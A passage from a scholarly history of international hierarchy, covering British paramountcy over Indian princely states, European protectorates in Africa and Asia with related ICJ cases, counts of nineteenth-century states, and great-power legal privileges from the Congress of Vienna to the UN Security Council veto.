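What Britain stood to lose probably explains the difference between the two results better than the quality of the arguments does. Britain lost little when Christian judges in Travancore tried a few European defendants, but officials regarded control of the telegraph as essential to the security of British rule.

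### The Nizam's claim to equality

Osman Ali Khan, the Nizam of Hyderabad, wanted Berar back. His father had leased it to Britain permanently in 1902. In September 1925 he wrote to the Viceroy, Lord Reading, that except in foreign affairs the Nizams had been as independent in Hyderabad as the British were in British India. He argued that because Berar involved no foreign power, the dispute was between two governments of equal standing, and he asked for a commission to examine it.

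Reading replied on 27 March 1926, with the authority of the cabinet minister for India, that no Indian ruler could "justifiably claim to negotiate with the British Government on an equal footing". He wrote that British supremacy existed independently of treaties. He reminded the Nizam that no succession in Hyderabad was valid without the King-Emperor's recognition, and that his title of "Faithful Ally" did not set him apart from other princes. Reading also claimed for Britain the right to decide all disputes between states, and between a state and Britain itself. A court of arbitration, he added, could only advise, and could not hear a case that London had already decided.

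Reading's examples prove that Britain was supreme in fact, but they are weaker evidence that it had acquired this position lawfully, since most of them came from British declarations made long after the treaty of 1800. Five barristers led by Sir Leslie Scott made that objection for a group of princes in 1928. They argued that each state kept every power it had not agreed to cede, that paramountcy covered only foreign affairs and security, and that usage counted only when it showed that a state had agreed. They warned that if paramountcy were itself a source of rights, only Britain's discretion would limit it.

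The Indian States Committee rejected most of this. It answered that nearly all the states had been subordinate to the Mughals, Marathas or Sikhs before the British came, and that Britain had rescued some and created others. This is a strong reply to the claim that they had all been fully sovereign. The committee argued less convincingly that the princes' long list of grievances proved that paramountcy reached beyond any agreement, since complaints about a practice do not show consent to it. Robert Holland, a senior British official, had conceded in 1919 that the body of usage had grown up by a process "to some extent arbitrary". The committee declined to define paramountcy and concluded that "Paramountcy must remain paramount" and adapt to changing needs.

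### What a prince could still decide

No prince could make war. Some kept forces that served in Britain's campaigns, and others paid tribute or assigned land for defence. In 1891 soldiers in Manipur, in the north-east, resisted the arrest of the ruler's brother, and the state's leaders beheaded five British officers. Britain charged those responsible with waging war against the Queen and put them on trial. Their counsel argued that Manipur was independent and had repelled an attack. The government answered that armed resistance to arrest was rebellion, and that international law did not apply to its relations with the states.

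Princes could not make treaties with foreign powers, or cede land to one another without British approval. Foreign governments held Britain responsible for what happened in the states, and Britain protected the states' subjects abroad.

In 1891 Britain declared that no succession was valid without its recognition. From 1917 a direct natural heir succeeded as a matter of course, but Britain still decided disputed claims, and adoptions required its consent. When a ruler was a child, Britain arranged his education and his state's administration, and princes complained that such administrations had signed away their rights.

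The princes mostly kept control of their courts and taxes. British Indian law did not apply to their subjects, who could not appeal to British courts. This legal separation was the only feature that all the states shared. Britain had jurisdiction over its garrisons, many railway lines, most cases against European British subjects, and some cases against its own employees. In the smallest estates of Kathiawar and Gujarat, officers appointed by Britain's local agents did much of the judicial and revenue work for groups of chiefs. These estates were close to what Watson calls empire, while Hyderabad and Travancore were between hegemony and dominion.

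Britain was obliged to defend the princes against invasion and revolt and to preserve their dynasties. It also claimed a duty to their subjects, so a prince who asked for help against rebels had to accept an inquiry into their grievances. The Indian States Committee counted eighteen active interventions in ten years, nine of them for maladministration, and in three cases the ruler lost his powers. The count understates British influence because it leaves out the daily advice of Residents, which a prince had good reason to follow.

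A prince with a complaint could petition the Viceroy and then London. Britain accepted a procedure for impartial commissions in 1920 but had not used it by 1929. The Chamber of Princes, which met from 1921, was only consultative, and the Nizam kept away from it. Even in 1928, Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda and Travancore declined to share a lawyer with the other states.

### Independence without protection, 1947–48

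The princes had asked Britain not to transfer its powers over them to an Indian government without their consent, and the committee had supported them. Britain formally honoured this request in 1947, when the Indian Independence Act ended the Crown's suzerainty and its treaties with the states without transferring either to India or Pakistan. In the British view, each state thereby regained every power it had ceded.

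V. P. Menon, the senior official of India's new department for the states, saw that the treaties had gone too. He told his minister, Vallabhbhai Patel, that they would be "writing on a clean slate, unhampered by treaties". The agreements that had limited the princes had also protected them, and no outside power now had a duty to do so. The Crimean Khanate had been in the same position after 1774. *From Raj to Republic*, a history of this transition, describes paramountcy as ultimately a political fact that law did not constrain. That is too strong for the years when Travancore could partly win a lawsuit, but it fits the speed of the collapse.

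In July the last Viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, pressed the princes to accede to one of the two new countries, which meant giving up only defence, foreign affairs and communications. They already had little control over these, so the offer resembled their old position. Travancore, whose ministers had argued for undivided sovereignty since the 1860s, announced that it would be independent, then gave in at the end of the month after an attacker stabbed its chief minister. By 15 August nearly all the states within India's borders had acceded. Over the next few years India merged or reorganised them and paid their rulers pensions, which it abolished in 1971.

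For a few weeks in 1947 the princes had a legal claim to sovereignty, the highest status in international society, but hardly any of them had the power to keep it. Kashmir's ruler held out until October, when an invasion from Pakistan's side of the border drove him to accede to India.

The Nizam, a Muslim ruling a mostly Hindu population, held out longest. He had declared in June 1947 that he would resume independence, and in November he signed an agreement with India that kept existing arrangements for a year. Relations broke down over violence by a militia that supported him and over Indian restrictions on trade. On 21 August 1948 Hyderabad appealed to the United Nations Security Council, whose rules allow non-member states to bring disputes. India replied that Hyderabad was not a state in that sense and never had been, much as Reading had told the Nizam in 1926.

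Indian troops invaded on 13 September. The Council put the appeal on its agenda three days later, without deciding whether Hyderabad had the right to make it. The Nizam's forces surrendered on 17 September, and he then withdrew the appeal. The Council heard both sides but took no decision. India kept the Nizam as ceremonial head of Hyderabad until 1956, when it divided the state among neighbouring Indian states.

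## Protectorates in Africa and Asia, and the states that disappeared

The list of states that political scientists most often use for the nineteenth century comes from the Correlates of War project, which American researchers began in the 1960s to study wars statistically. It has 23 states for 1820 and omits most of Africa and Asia, including Hyderabad, which had a dynasty, a treaty with Britain and millions of subjects. Butcher and Griffiths (2025), in *Before Colonization*, conclude that there were more states in 1825 than there are today. They count about 219 for 1820, compared with 193 to 196 now.

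### Why the two counts differ

The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) counts a state as a member of the international system before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and resident diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, headed by a chargé d'affaires or higher. The project's founders wanted to include states that were players in world politics more than pawns, and they needed a simple sign that a government was free to run its own affairs. They found that other governments usually followed Britain and France in deciding whom to treat as independent. Most Latin American republics met this test only decades after other governments recognised them, because the permanent missions came late. Many Asian and African states never met it, including some that had fought Britain or France and signed treaties with them.

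Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths replaced the diplomatic test in their International System(s) Dataset. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) requires a state to have a population of at least 10,000, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. The first version set the minimum population at 100,000 and contained 363 states for the period since 1816. Lowering the minimum and searching the sources more thoroughly added 120 states and removed one, for a total of 482.

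Small populations explain the gap as much as European prejudice does. According to *Alternative international systems* (2015), an earlier article on the same data, the first version contained 96 states that the older list excluded, and only twenty of these had more than 500,000 people. Most of the other 76 would have failed both older tests.

Our World in Data's *Sovereign state* (2023) explains that a state in the dataset must control its foreign relations. A vassal state whose ruler signed them away therefore drops out, even if he kept his throne, courts and taxes. Jaipur and Jodhpur drop out in 1818, when they became British dependants, and Hyderabad, which had signed in 1798, never appears. Tributaries that ran their own diplomacy do count, so Vietnam appears from 1816 to 1883, under the name Annam, although its rulers took investiture from Beijing. The 2015 article leaves open whether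 missions to China expressed subordination or convenience.

The dataset therefore lists independent centres. It corrects the map of the nineteenth century, but it cannot show whether ranked orders were the norm in human history, because it excludes most subordinate polities. Its dates can also be arbitrary. It dates the end of Waikato, a Māori polity, to 28 October 1835, when chiefs in northern New Zealand declared the country independent as the United Tribes, although Waikato's leading chief did not sign the declaration until 1839.

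The two registers converge around the First World War, by which time most of the additional states had lost their independence. In *Colonization*, a set of short pieces about the book, Griffiths (2025) writes that the study of international relations has excluded hundreds of states, and suggests that their disappearance may be "the largest state extinction event in history". Europe lost states too. Ten of the 120 that the second version added are German states that ended in August 1866, when they joined a federation under Prussia. In Africa and Asia the main cause was colonial rule, but where the register records the end of a state, the old government often remained in place under a treaty and a resident official. Griffiths notes that many of these states survived inside empires that governed through their institutions.

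### States whose authority thinned outwards

Butcher and Griffiths divide the states they found into "billiard balls" and "bull's-eyes". A billiard-ball state has a clear border and uniform central control within it. In a bull's-eye state, the ruler's control weakens with distance from the capital. His own officials might govern the land around the capital, while lords farther out kept their own laws, taxes and soldiers and owed him tribute and troops. Beyond them were chiefs who paid tribute when his army was near and might also pay his neighbour. Historians of Southeast Asia call this pattern a mandala, after the circular diagrams of Hindu and Buddhist art. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of their book, *Before Colonization*, most states outside Europe and East Asia were bull's-eyes in the nineteenth century.

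Watson asked how often empires had a core of direct rule surrounded by rings of looser control. Butcher and Griffiths find that this was the usual form in South Asia, Southeast Asia and West Africa. They explain that replacing local lords required a government to move soldiers, tax money and orders over long distances, which was usually expensive where roads were poor and people few. They call the ability to move people, goods and ideas "interaction capacity".

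Butcher and Griffiths find that, in the regions they studied, war and trade led to decentralisation at least as often as to centralisation, whereas much writing on Europe holds that both drive rulers to centralise. Their best example is pepper, which many small ports on the coast of northern Sumatra could grow and export. The sultan of Aceh therefore could not monopolise the trade, and dozens of "pepper-rajas" became nearly independent of him. Pepper money also helped Deli and Asahan break away from the sultanate of Siak. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, which compares the Oyo Empire in West Africa with Mysore in southern India, concludes that competition between states shaped their internal structure only where interaction capacity was already high.

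The 2015 article concludes that the nature of hierarchy varied across these regions much more than anarchy did. This supports Waltz on one point, since the centres in the register had no common ruler. It counts against his view of states as like units, because a centre that left courts, taxes and armies to its vassals had different functions from a European ministry. The article also finds that wars between states were more frequent but less intense where states were decentralised. The finding about intensity is less certain because reliable death figures are often missing.

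Where the outer rings of two states overlapped, a polity could have two overlords. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Cambodia's kings paid tribute to both Siam (now Thailand) and Vietnam. Like his predecessors, King Norodom acknowledged two overlords. He accepted French protection in August 1863, and a few months later he secretly signed a treaty that acknowledged him as Siam's vassal. France insisted on an exclusive protectorate, and in 1867 Siam gave up its claim in return for French acceptance of Siamese control over two western provinces.

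### The treaty of protection

European governments dealt with such states under a legal system in which one authority was supposed to answer for each territory, but they did not always want to pay for governing it. A treaty of protection suited them because it kept out rival powers at little cost while the local ruler went on governing.

Britain signed some 350 such treaties with chiefs in the Niger delta, in what is now southern Nigeria. Urhobo Digital Library Museum's *Colonial History* discusses one of them, the 1884 treaty with the Itsekiri people, and describes a form that officials used repeatedly in other parts of Nigeria. For inland peoples, they left out the article about privileges for British ships. The form also committed the chiefs who signed to act on British consuls' advice about justice, trade and good government, which gave Britain a way into their internal affairs from the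 beginning.

In November 1884 Bismarck, the German chancellor, brought fourteen states together in Berlin to agree on trade and navigation in the Congo and Niger basins and on rules for claiming African coasts. No ruler from sub-Saharan Africa took part. The conference ended in February 1885 with the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*. Article 34 required a power that took possession of land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could make their own claims. Article 35 required the signatories to establish enough authority in "the regions occupied by them" on the coasts to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade.

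Article 35 does not mention protectorates. Britain had resisted including them because it did not want a duty to administer every place where a consul had collected signatures. A power could therefore keep its rivals out of a stretch of coast by sending a letter, without governing it. Neither article covered the interior. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that powers often claimed land there later without showing that they occupied it.

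The Act protected the signatories against one another. The African rulers whose treaties supported the claims had no right to be notified or to object. Yet the delegates knew that African states existed. When they extended free trade to the east coast, they made it subject to the consent of any "independent Sovereign State" there, which included Zanzibar. Britain made Zanzibar a protectorate five years later.

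### Foreign affairs first, internal powers afterwards

Tunisia shows how a protectorate could extend from foreign affairs to internal government. It was nominally an Ottoman province, but its ruler, the bey, had long conducted his own diplomacy. In the spring of 1881 French troops invaded from Algeria, and on 12 May the bey signed the Treaty of Bardo. He promised to conclude no international agreement without France's prior consent, accepted a French resident minister and let French diplomats represent Tunisia abroad. France promised to protect him and his dynasty and to see that Tunisia's existing treaties with other powers were carried out. In the Convention of La Marsa, in June 1883, the next bey agreed to introduce whatever administrative, judicial and financial reforms France considered useful. In return, France guaranteed his debts.

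The second agreement followed from the first, because foreigners already had a large role in Tunisia's internal government. Since 1869 a commission representing European creditors had supervised its finances, and European consuls tried their own nationals. France could not have sole charge of Tunisia's foreign relations while other governments held these positions, and those governments were more willing to give them up if French officials and judges took their place.

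Other protectors took the same steps in the same order.

| State | Foreign relations surrendered | Internal control | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 1863, to France | 1884 | Independent in 1953 |
| Tunisia | 1881, to France | 1883 | Independent in 1956 |
| Madagascar | 1885, to France | 1895 | Annexed in 1896, independent in 1960 |
| Johor (Malaya) | 1885, to Britain | 1914 | Now a state of Malaysia |
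| Brunei | 1888, to Britain | 1906 | Independent in 1984 |
| Korea | 1905, to Japan | 1907 | Annexed in 1910, two states since 1948 |

Emperor Kojong of Korea hastened the change by appealing abroad. In 1907 he sent three envoys to the Hague peace conference to protest against the Japanese protectorate. The conference would not admit them because Japan now conducted Korea's foreign relations. It did admit Bulgaria, which was still legally an Ottoman vassal. In July Japan made Kojong abdicate, took control of Korea's laws and senior appointments, and disbanded its army.

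Control of a state's foreign relations did not always lead to control of its internal affairs. In 1910 Bhutan agreed to accept British guidance in its external relations, and Britain promised not to interfere in its internal administration, a promise it kept. Bhutan had few foreign residents, no foreign debt and little trade, so other governments had no interests there for Britain to manage. In Perak, on the Malay peninsula, internal control came first because Britain wanted to end fighting over the tin mines. In 1874 Perak's sultan agreed to follow a British Resident's advice on everything except Malay religion and custom.

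### Old Calabar

Old Calabar was a group of trading towns on the Cross River, near the present border between Nigeria and Cameroon. On 10 September 1884 its kings and chiefs signed a treaty with a British consul, in which Queen Victoria extended to them her "gracious favour and protection". In Article II they promised not to correspond or make treaties with any foreign power without British approval. The treaty did not define their territory. A consul later reported that the territory reached the Cameroon Mountains, although the chiefs had withdrawn from the easternmost part.

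In 1885 Britain proclaimed a protectorate over the "Niger Districts", which combined Old Calabar with the other treaty territories of the delta. In March 1913 Britain agreed on a border with Germany, which then held Cameroon. The agreement put Bakassi, a peninsula that the chiefs of Old Calabar had ruled, on the German side. After the First World War the area came under a League of Nations mandate, and after 1960 Nigeria and Cameroon were independent neighbours. They fought over the peninsula in the 1990s, and Cameroon took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for cases between states.

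Nigeria argued that the 1884 treaty gave Britain a duty to protect the land and a right to control its diplomacy, but no ownership. It said the kings and chiefs had kept their sovereignty, so Britain could not transfer it to Germany. Cameroon answered that the treaty had created a "colonial protectorate", which in the practice of the time hardly differed from a colony where territory was concerned. In Cameroon's view, the key feature of such a protectorate was that the protector could cede land without asking the inhabitants.

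In *Cameroon v. Nigeria*, the ICJ (2002) decided for Cameroon. The court held that a treaty's title does not settle its legal effect. It found that some treaties of protection left an existing state sovereign, as in Morocco, Tunisia, Madagascar, Bahrain and Qatar, but that in sub-Saharan Africa European powers had made such treaties with important local rulers who were not states. The judges quoted Max Huber, the Swiss arbitrator who decided a dispute over a Southeast Asian island in 1928, who wrote that this kind of treaty "is not an agreement between equals" but a way of organising a colony through its inhabitants' own rulers. Although international law no longer allows a state to acquire territory in this way, the judges applied the law of the time, under the principle of intertemporal law.

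The judges found no convincing evidence of a central authority above the separate towns of Old Calabar. Britain had regarded itself from the start as administering the area, and a consul wrote in 1888 that consular officers did so. The British orders that listed protectorates and protected states never mentioned Old Calabar. The judges considered regular meetings between the protector and the rulers typical of an international protectorate, but Nigeria could not show that these had taken place. Nor could it say when the kings and chiefs had ceased to be a separate entity. The judges also found no protest by the kings and chiefs against the agreement of 1913, and no act by which those rulers passed land to Nigeria in 1960. They concluded that the treaty had not established an international protectorate and that Britain had been entitled to fix the border.

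Three judges dissented, objecting strongly to the majority's reading of the treaty. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma* sets out Nigeria's argument that a treaty of protection "in no way transferred sovereignty". If Britain had ignored the treaty and ruled directly, its officials would also have held few meetings with the chiefs as rulers and left the town off their lists. This part of the majority's evidence therefore fits a broken treaty as well as it fits one that had never recognised a state. The chiefs' failure to protest in 1913 proves little either, since they had promised in 1884 not to write to Germany without British permission. On this point the majority reasoned much as British officials in India had about usage.

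The finding about central authority is stronger. Butcher and Griffiths had good reason to include African states, and their list for West Africa has Benin and the Aro Confederacy, two of Old Calabar's neighbours, but not Old Calabar. The same lists make the judges' general statement about sub-Saharan Africa hard to accept. Ashanti, Dahomey and Sokoto were large states with armies, and Europeans had visited and bargained with their rulers for decades. The outcome probably did not depend on the treaty, because the judges also held that Nigeria had accepted the 1913 border long before disputing it. Nigeria completed its handover of the peninsula in 2008.

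### Morocco before the same court

In the Treaty of Fez, signed on 30 March 1912, Morocco gave up control of both its foreign relations and its internal government. Sultan Abd al-Hafid accepted whatever administrative, judicial, financial and military reforms France thought useful. A French Resident-General became his only channel to foreign governments, and his decrees needed the Resident-General's approval. France promised to respect his religious standing and to support him against any danger to his person or throne. Spain administered a northern zone in the sultan's name under a separate agreement with France, which the sultan did not sign.

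In 1948 the French administration restricted imports into its zone of Morocco but exempted goods from France. The United States objected, and France took the dispute to the ICJ. In 1952 the judges held that Morocco had remained a sovereign state under the Treaty of Fez, a contract by which France exercised certain sovereign powers on its behalf, including nearly all its foreign relations. Since Morocco was still a separate state, its older treaties remained in force, among them the Act of Algeciras (1906), which guaranteed economic equality among foreign nations. The exemption was unlawful because French goods were also foreign goods in Morocco.

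The judges also limited American privileges. American consuls could try civil and criminal cases between Americans, but could no longer claim the wider jurisdiction that other powers had given up. Americans were also subject to Moroccan taxes.

The two judgments treat similar promises differently. Both Morocco and Old Calabar had agreed to make no foreign agreements without the protector's approval, and Morocco had given up far more control at home. They differed in what they had been before their protectorates. Morocco had a dynasty that claimed the whole country, foreign legations in Tangier and treaties with many European states. In a 1923 dispute between Britain and France over nationality in Tunis and Morocco, the ICJ's predecessor advised that a protector's powers depend on the particular treaty and on the terms on which other states recognised the protectorate. Under this rule, a ruler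 with few foreign treaties had little to rely on.

The distinction between the two kinds of protectorate therefore rested on earlier European recognition, and so did the Correlates of War list. That project ends Morocco's membership of the state system on the day of the Treaty of Fez, although the ICJ found that Morocco remained a sovereign state under that treaty. The two differ because the project was identifying who could act in world politics, while the judges were deciding whose rights and obligations continued.

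### What the treaties protected in practice

Jaja, the ruler of Opobo in the Niger delta, asked what protection meant before he signed a treaty of protection with Britain in 1884. The consul assured him in writing that the Queen did not want his country or his markets, and Jaja had the clause on free trade removed. He continued to control the palm-oil trade on his river and keep British merchants out of the inland markets. In 1887 another consul, Harry Johnston, invited him aboard a British warship under a promise of safety and deported him. A British naval officer then tried him at Accra and sent him into exile.

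Courts in the protectorates gave little help. In 1904 the Maasai of British East Africa agreed to give up much of their grazing land in return for a northern reserve that was to last as long as the Maasai existed as a race. A few years later the government moved them out of the reserve under a second agreement. Some of them sued, arguing that the signatories of the second agreement could not bind the rest. In 1913 judges in the protectorate dismissed the case, ruling that the agreements were treaties between the Crown and a foreign people, which no domestic court could enforce. The Maasai were thus enough like a state to keep their treaties out of domestic courts, although under the reasoning of 2002 such rulers were not enough like states for international law to uphold their treaties.

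The treaties did offer some protection against third parties. Three Tswana chiefs from the Bechuanaland protectorate in southern Africa used theirs more successfully than Jaja had. In 1895 they travelled to London to stop the government from handing their lands to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company. They won over churches and newspapers, and the Colonial Secretary agreed to leave most of the land under the Crown. Bechuanaland became Botswana in 1966.

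### Powers kept and powers lost

Protected rulers could make treaties only with the protector's consent. They could not make war on their own account, although their subjects fought in the protector's wars. The protector of a state such as Morocco made agreements on that state's behalf and had to respect its earlier treaties. In a colonial protectorate, the protector made agreements in its own name and could give land away.

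Dynasties usually continued, provided the protector approved of the heir. When a prince of Zanzibar seized the palace in August 1896 without British consent, British warships shelled it for about forty minutes and Britain installed another man. France deposed the bey of Tunis in 1943 and the sultan of Morocco in 1953, despite its treaty promises to defend their thrones. The ICJ had called Morocco sovereign a year before the sultan was deposed. His removal made him a national hero, and France had to let him return in 1955.

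Local courts generally continued to try local people, while consuls or the protector's judges tried Europeans. Taxes show most clearly how far control had spread. Britain proclaimed a protectorate over the interior of Sierra Leone in 1896 and imposed a tax on every house there two years later, which led to a war. In Tunisia the taxes remained formally the bey's, but French officials ran the treasury.

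The protector owed the rulers of a protectorate defence against outsiders and, in the better treaties, respect for their religion and dynasty. A ruler with a complaint against the protector could petition its government or look for allies among its public, but could not go to an international court. Britain in 1923 and the United States in 1952 contested French policy in Tunisia and Morocco before such courts to defend their own nationals' rights, and neither protected state was a party. A ruler under two rival overlords could sometimes play one off against the other, as the Romanian princes had, but a protectorate was meant to exclude a second patron.

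### Which states came back

Butcher and Griffiths list states that "died" and later returned, among them Fiji, Korea and Cambodia. Legal status helped some of these states return. Morocco and Tunisia became independent in 1956 by ending a protectorate, and their pre-colonial treaties and borders gave them a clear claim to be the same states as before. Bahrain and Qatar did likewise in 1971.

A state's chance of regaining independence depended more on remaining a separate unit than on surviving in law. Madagascar and Korea lost their legal existence through annexation, and Fiji's leading chiefs ceded their three-year-old kingdom to Britain in 1874. All three peoples recovered independence because the ruling power had administered each country separately. Benin, Sokoto and the towns of Old Calabar had become parts of Nigeria, which gained independence as a whole in 1960. The new African governments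 kept the borders that colonial powers had drawn for their own convenience, under a principle that lawyers call *uti possidetis*, because redrawing them would have reopened disputes across the continent.

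## The legal privileges of the great powers from 1815 to the United Nations

Rulers under a protectorate ranked below the states that everyone recognised as sovereign. The recognised states also differed in rank, although lawyers had taught since the eighteenth century that they were equal.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the doctrine of sovereign equality its standard form in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He reasoned that nations are equal because they consist of men, who are equal by nature, and live together as free persons would without a government. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", he wrote, and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. It followed that whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for any other, and that each judges its own duties. But he also held that a state could voluntarily submit to another, and that all nations could use force against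 one that openly broke the laws of their society. The great powers later relied on both ideas when they wrote their privileges into treaties that smaller states signed and claimed to act for Europe as a whole.

Viola (2013), in *Stratificatory differentiation as a constitutive principle of the international system*, argues that states are not equal merely because they are alike. She borrows an example from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, that all numbers are equally numbers but are not equal to one another. Sharing the status of a state does not settle what rights come with it. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, therefore distinguish three kinds of equality. States are functionally equal if each governs itself and none may command another, legally equal if the same law applies to all of them in the same way, and politically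 equal if they have the same voice and vote in decisions.

### Vienna, Greece and Belgium

In September 1814 the ministers of Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, the main victors over Napoleon, agreed in Vienna to settle Europe's territorial questions among themselves and tell the other states afterwards. Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, protested on behalf of public law and the smaller states. His protests largely subsided after the four admitted France to their committee in January 1815. The full Congress of Vienna never met. The leading powers signed the treaty in June and invited most delegations to accede to it.

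The same congress also adopted a rule that treated states equally. Ambassadors had long quarrelled, sometimes violently, over whose ruler ranked higher. A committee proposed sorting the states into three classes, but the powers could not agree on where to put the larger republics, so they instead ranked ambassadors by the date each had announced his arrival. An ambassador from a small kingdom could now walk in front of Russia's if he had announced himself first.

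For the next few decades the five powers settled many disputes in joint conferences, a practice known as the Concert of Europe. In 1818 they promised to discuss other states' affairs only if those states invited them to and had the right to take part, but they did not let this promise limit them much.

Greek rebels adopted a republican constitution in 1827, during their war against the Ottoman sultan. In 1830 Britain, France and Russia, whose fleets had destroyed the sultan's navy, declared Greece an independent monarchy and drew its border. In 1832 they gave its throne to Otto, a teenage son of the king of Bavaria, in a convention that no Greek signed.

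Belgium, part of the Dutch kingdom since the settlement of 1815, revolted in 1830. The five powers met in London, imposed a ceasefire and recognised Belgian independence. They also made the new state permanently neutral, barred princes of their own dynasties from its throne, and fixed its border and its share of the Dutch debt. When the Belgians objected, the conference replied that each nation has its own rights, but "Europe also has her rights". The Dutch king refused the terms until 1838, even though a French army drove his garrison out of Antwerp in 1832.

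In both cases the powers claimed a right to command and enforced it, so for a time this was a governance hierarchy. Unlike the protectorates, it ended by creating sovereign states. None of the powers took Belgium, mainly because the others would not have allowed it.

### The judges at The Hague in 1907

The second Hague Peace Conference brought together 44 states, each with one vote. The first conference, in 1899, had set up a Permanent Court of Arbitration, which was only a list of arbitrators. Each state named up to four, and two states in a dispute could choose from the list. Nobody needed to rank the states, since the court had no permanent seats to share out.

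In 1907 the United States, with German and British support, proposed a true court with a small permanent bench. Eight powers (Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States) would each have a judge for a full twelve-year term, and the other states' judges would sit in rotation for shorter terms. *China's Participation in the Second Hague Conference* (2021) cites a complaint in a Chinese memorial that the conference had listed China as a third-class state.

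Ruy Barbosa, the head of Brazil's delegation, led the opposition. He compared sovereignty to the walls of a free citizen's house, within which large and small states could feel equally secure, according to an extract in Fundação Alexandre de Gusmão's *Rui Barbosa*. The legal historian Liliana Obregón summarises his argument that the plan would violate equality by writing the world's hierarchies into an institution, and would lead to deadlock and an arms race. The arms race argument makes sense if a state's rank depends on its armed strength, because states would then have a reason to buy warships to get a better seat.

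Brazil did not start from the principle of equality. *Law, Peace and Status* (Janssen 2024) argues from the delegation's telegrams that Brazil's call for equality was a strategy in a struggle over status. On 12 August Brazil's foreign minister, the Baron of Rio Branco, was still writing to Barbosa about Brazil, Argentina and Chile each having an arbitrator. By the end of the month Barbosa was defending the equality of all states and leading a Latin American coalition. Janssen finds that this raised Brazil's standing in the region and improved its relations with the United States, its main opponent at the conference. Brazil's motives suggest that it might have accepted a ranked court if it had been placed higher, though they do not weaken the argument for equality.

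China and several other weak states also opposed the plan. The American delegate Joseph Choate offered compromises, including an election in which each state would nominate a candidate and cast fifteen votes. This would have given the states an equal say in choosing the judges, but most would still have had no judge of their own. In October the conference approved a draft of 35 articles without a method for appointing the judges, and the court never came into being.

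The small states accepted a similar ranking for an International Prize Court, which would have heard only appeals about ships captured in war, whereas the other court could have ruled on any legal question that states submitted to it. The Prize Court never opened either, because no state ratified the treaty (lagen.nu, *Convention (XII) relative to the Creation of an International Prize Court*, 1907).

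Mitchell (2021), in *Towards an “Asian Faction” in International Law*, concludes that the weak states defeated several of the great powers' proposals but did not turn their coalition into a lasting organisation. They could stop a ranked court merely by withholding consent. In 1920 governments settled how to choose the judges of a world court by agreeing that the Council and the Assembly of the new League of Nations would each vote on the candidates. Great powers had more weight in the Council and small states in the Assembly, so neither group could choose the bench alone. The United Nations still elects the judges of the International Court of Justice this way.

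### Permanent seats and graded mandates

The founders of the League of Nations first planned a Council of great powers only. Belgium and other small states objected at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, and the final Covenant added four elected members to the five permanent ones. The United States never joined, so the Council began with four of each. It normally decided by unanimity, so even an elected member could block a decision. Brazil did this in March 1926, when it held up Germany's admission because it wanted a permanent seat too. It did not get one and left the League.

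The League also ranked peoples in law. The victors had taken Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces, and under Article 22 of the Covenant they held them as mandates on behalf of the League. Class A covered Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Palestine, which the Covenant treated as nearly ready for independence but still in need of advice. In Class B territories, mostly in central Africa, the mandatory power governed directly but had to keep trade open to other League members and could not build military bases. It could govern a Class C territory, such as South West Africa or Nauru, as part of its own country.

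Viola traces such distinctions to the "standard of civilisation", by which nineteenth-century lawyers decided which non-European states could enjoy full legal rights. Europeans set the requirements and judged whether a state met them. A state needed an organised bureaucracy, had to guarantee life, property and trade, and had to abandon practices that Europeans condemned.

Unlike the ruler of a colonial protectorate, a mandatory power owed duties to an outside body, the League, and had to report to it every year. The mandatory power could not lawfully annex the territory, although the League had no means of forcing it to obey. In 1946 the United Nations refused South Africa's request to absorb South West Africa. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's presence there was illegal, and the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

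### The veto at San Francisco

Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States drafted the plan for the United Nations before the other members saw it. They wanted a Security Council with permanent seats for themselves and France, and a veto for each. Fifty states met in San Francisco in April 1945 to turn the plan into a Charter.

Most small states accepted that the Council could not send troops against a great power, because that would mean another world war, but they objected to a veto over milder steps. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, so that no single power could prevent an inquiry or a recommendation. Other delegations sent the sponsors a list of 23 questions about how the veto would work. The sponsors replied that even an investigation could begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement,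 so each of them needed to be able to stop it at the start. They conceded only that no member could veto discussion of a dispute, and the Soviet Union agreed to that in June after an American envoy appealed to Stalin.

The sponsors mainly argued that there would be no Charter without the veto. The American senator Tom Connally told the delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

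Small states had an equal vote in both 1907 and 1945 but got very different results, probably because they had more to lose by refusing in 1945. A state that rejected the court in 1907 lost very little, whereas many of the delegates in 1945 came from countries that had just been invaded, and they needed the great powers inside an organisation more than the great powers needed them. This fits Viola and colleagues' general point that such negotiations favour states with more resources and less need of agreement.

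The UN Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members" (Article 2(1)), but it also gives legal privileges to five of them, which Article 23 names as permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 27, Council decisions on anything but procedure need nine votes out of fifteen (originally seven out of eleven), and a vote against by any permanent member defeats them. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on enforcement. Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment to the Charter, so none of them can lose its veto without its consent.

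The voting rule also gives the elected members some power. The five permanent members need at least four other votes, so seven elected members can block a resolution by refusing to support it. The Charter has also been amended despite the restrictions in Article 108. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. Only one permanent member voted in favour, yet all five ratified the change within two years.

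### Simpson and Bull

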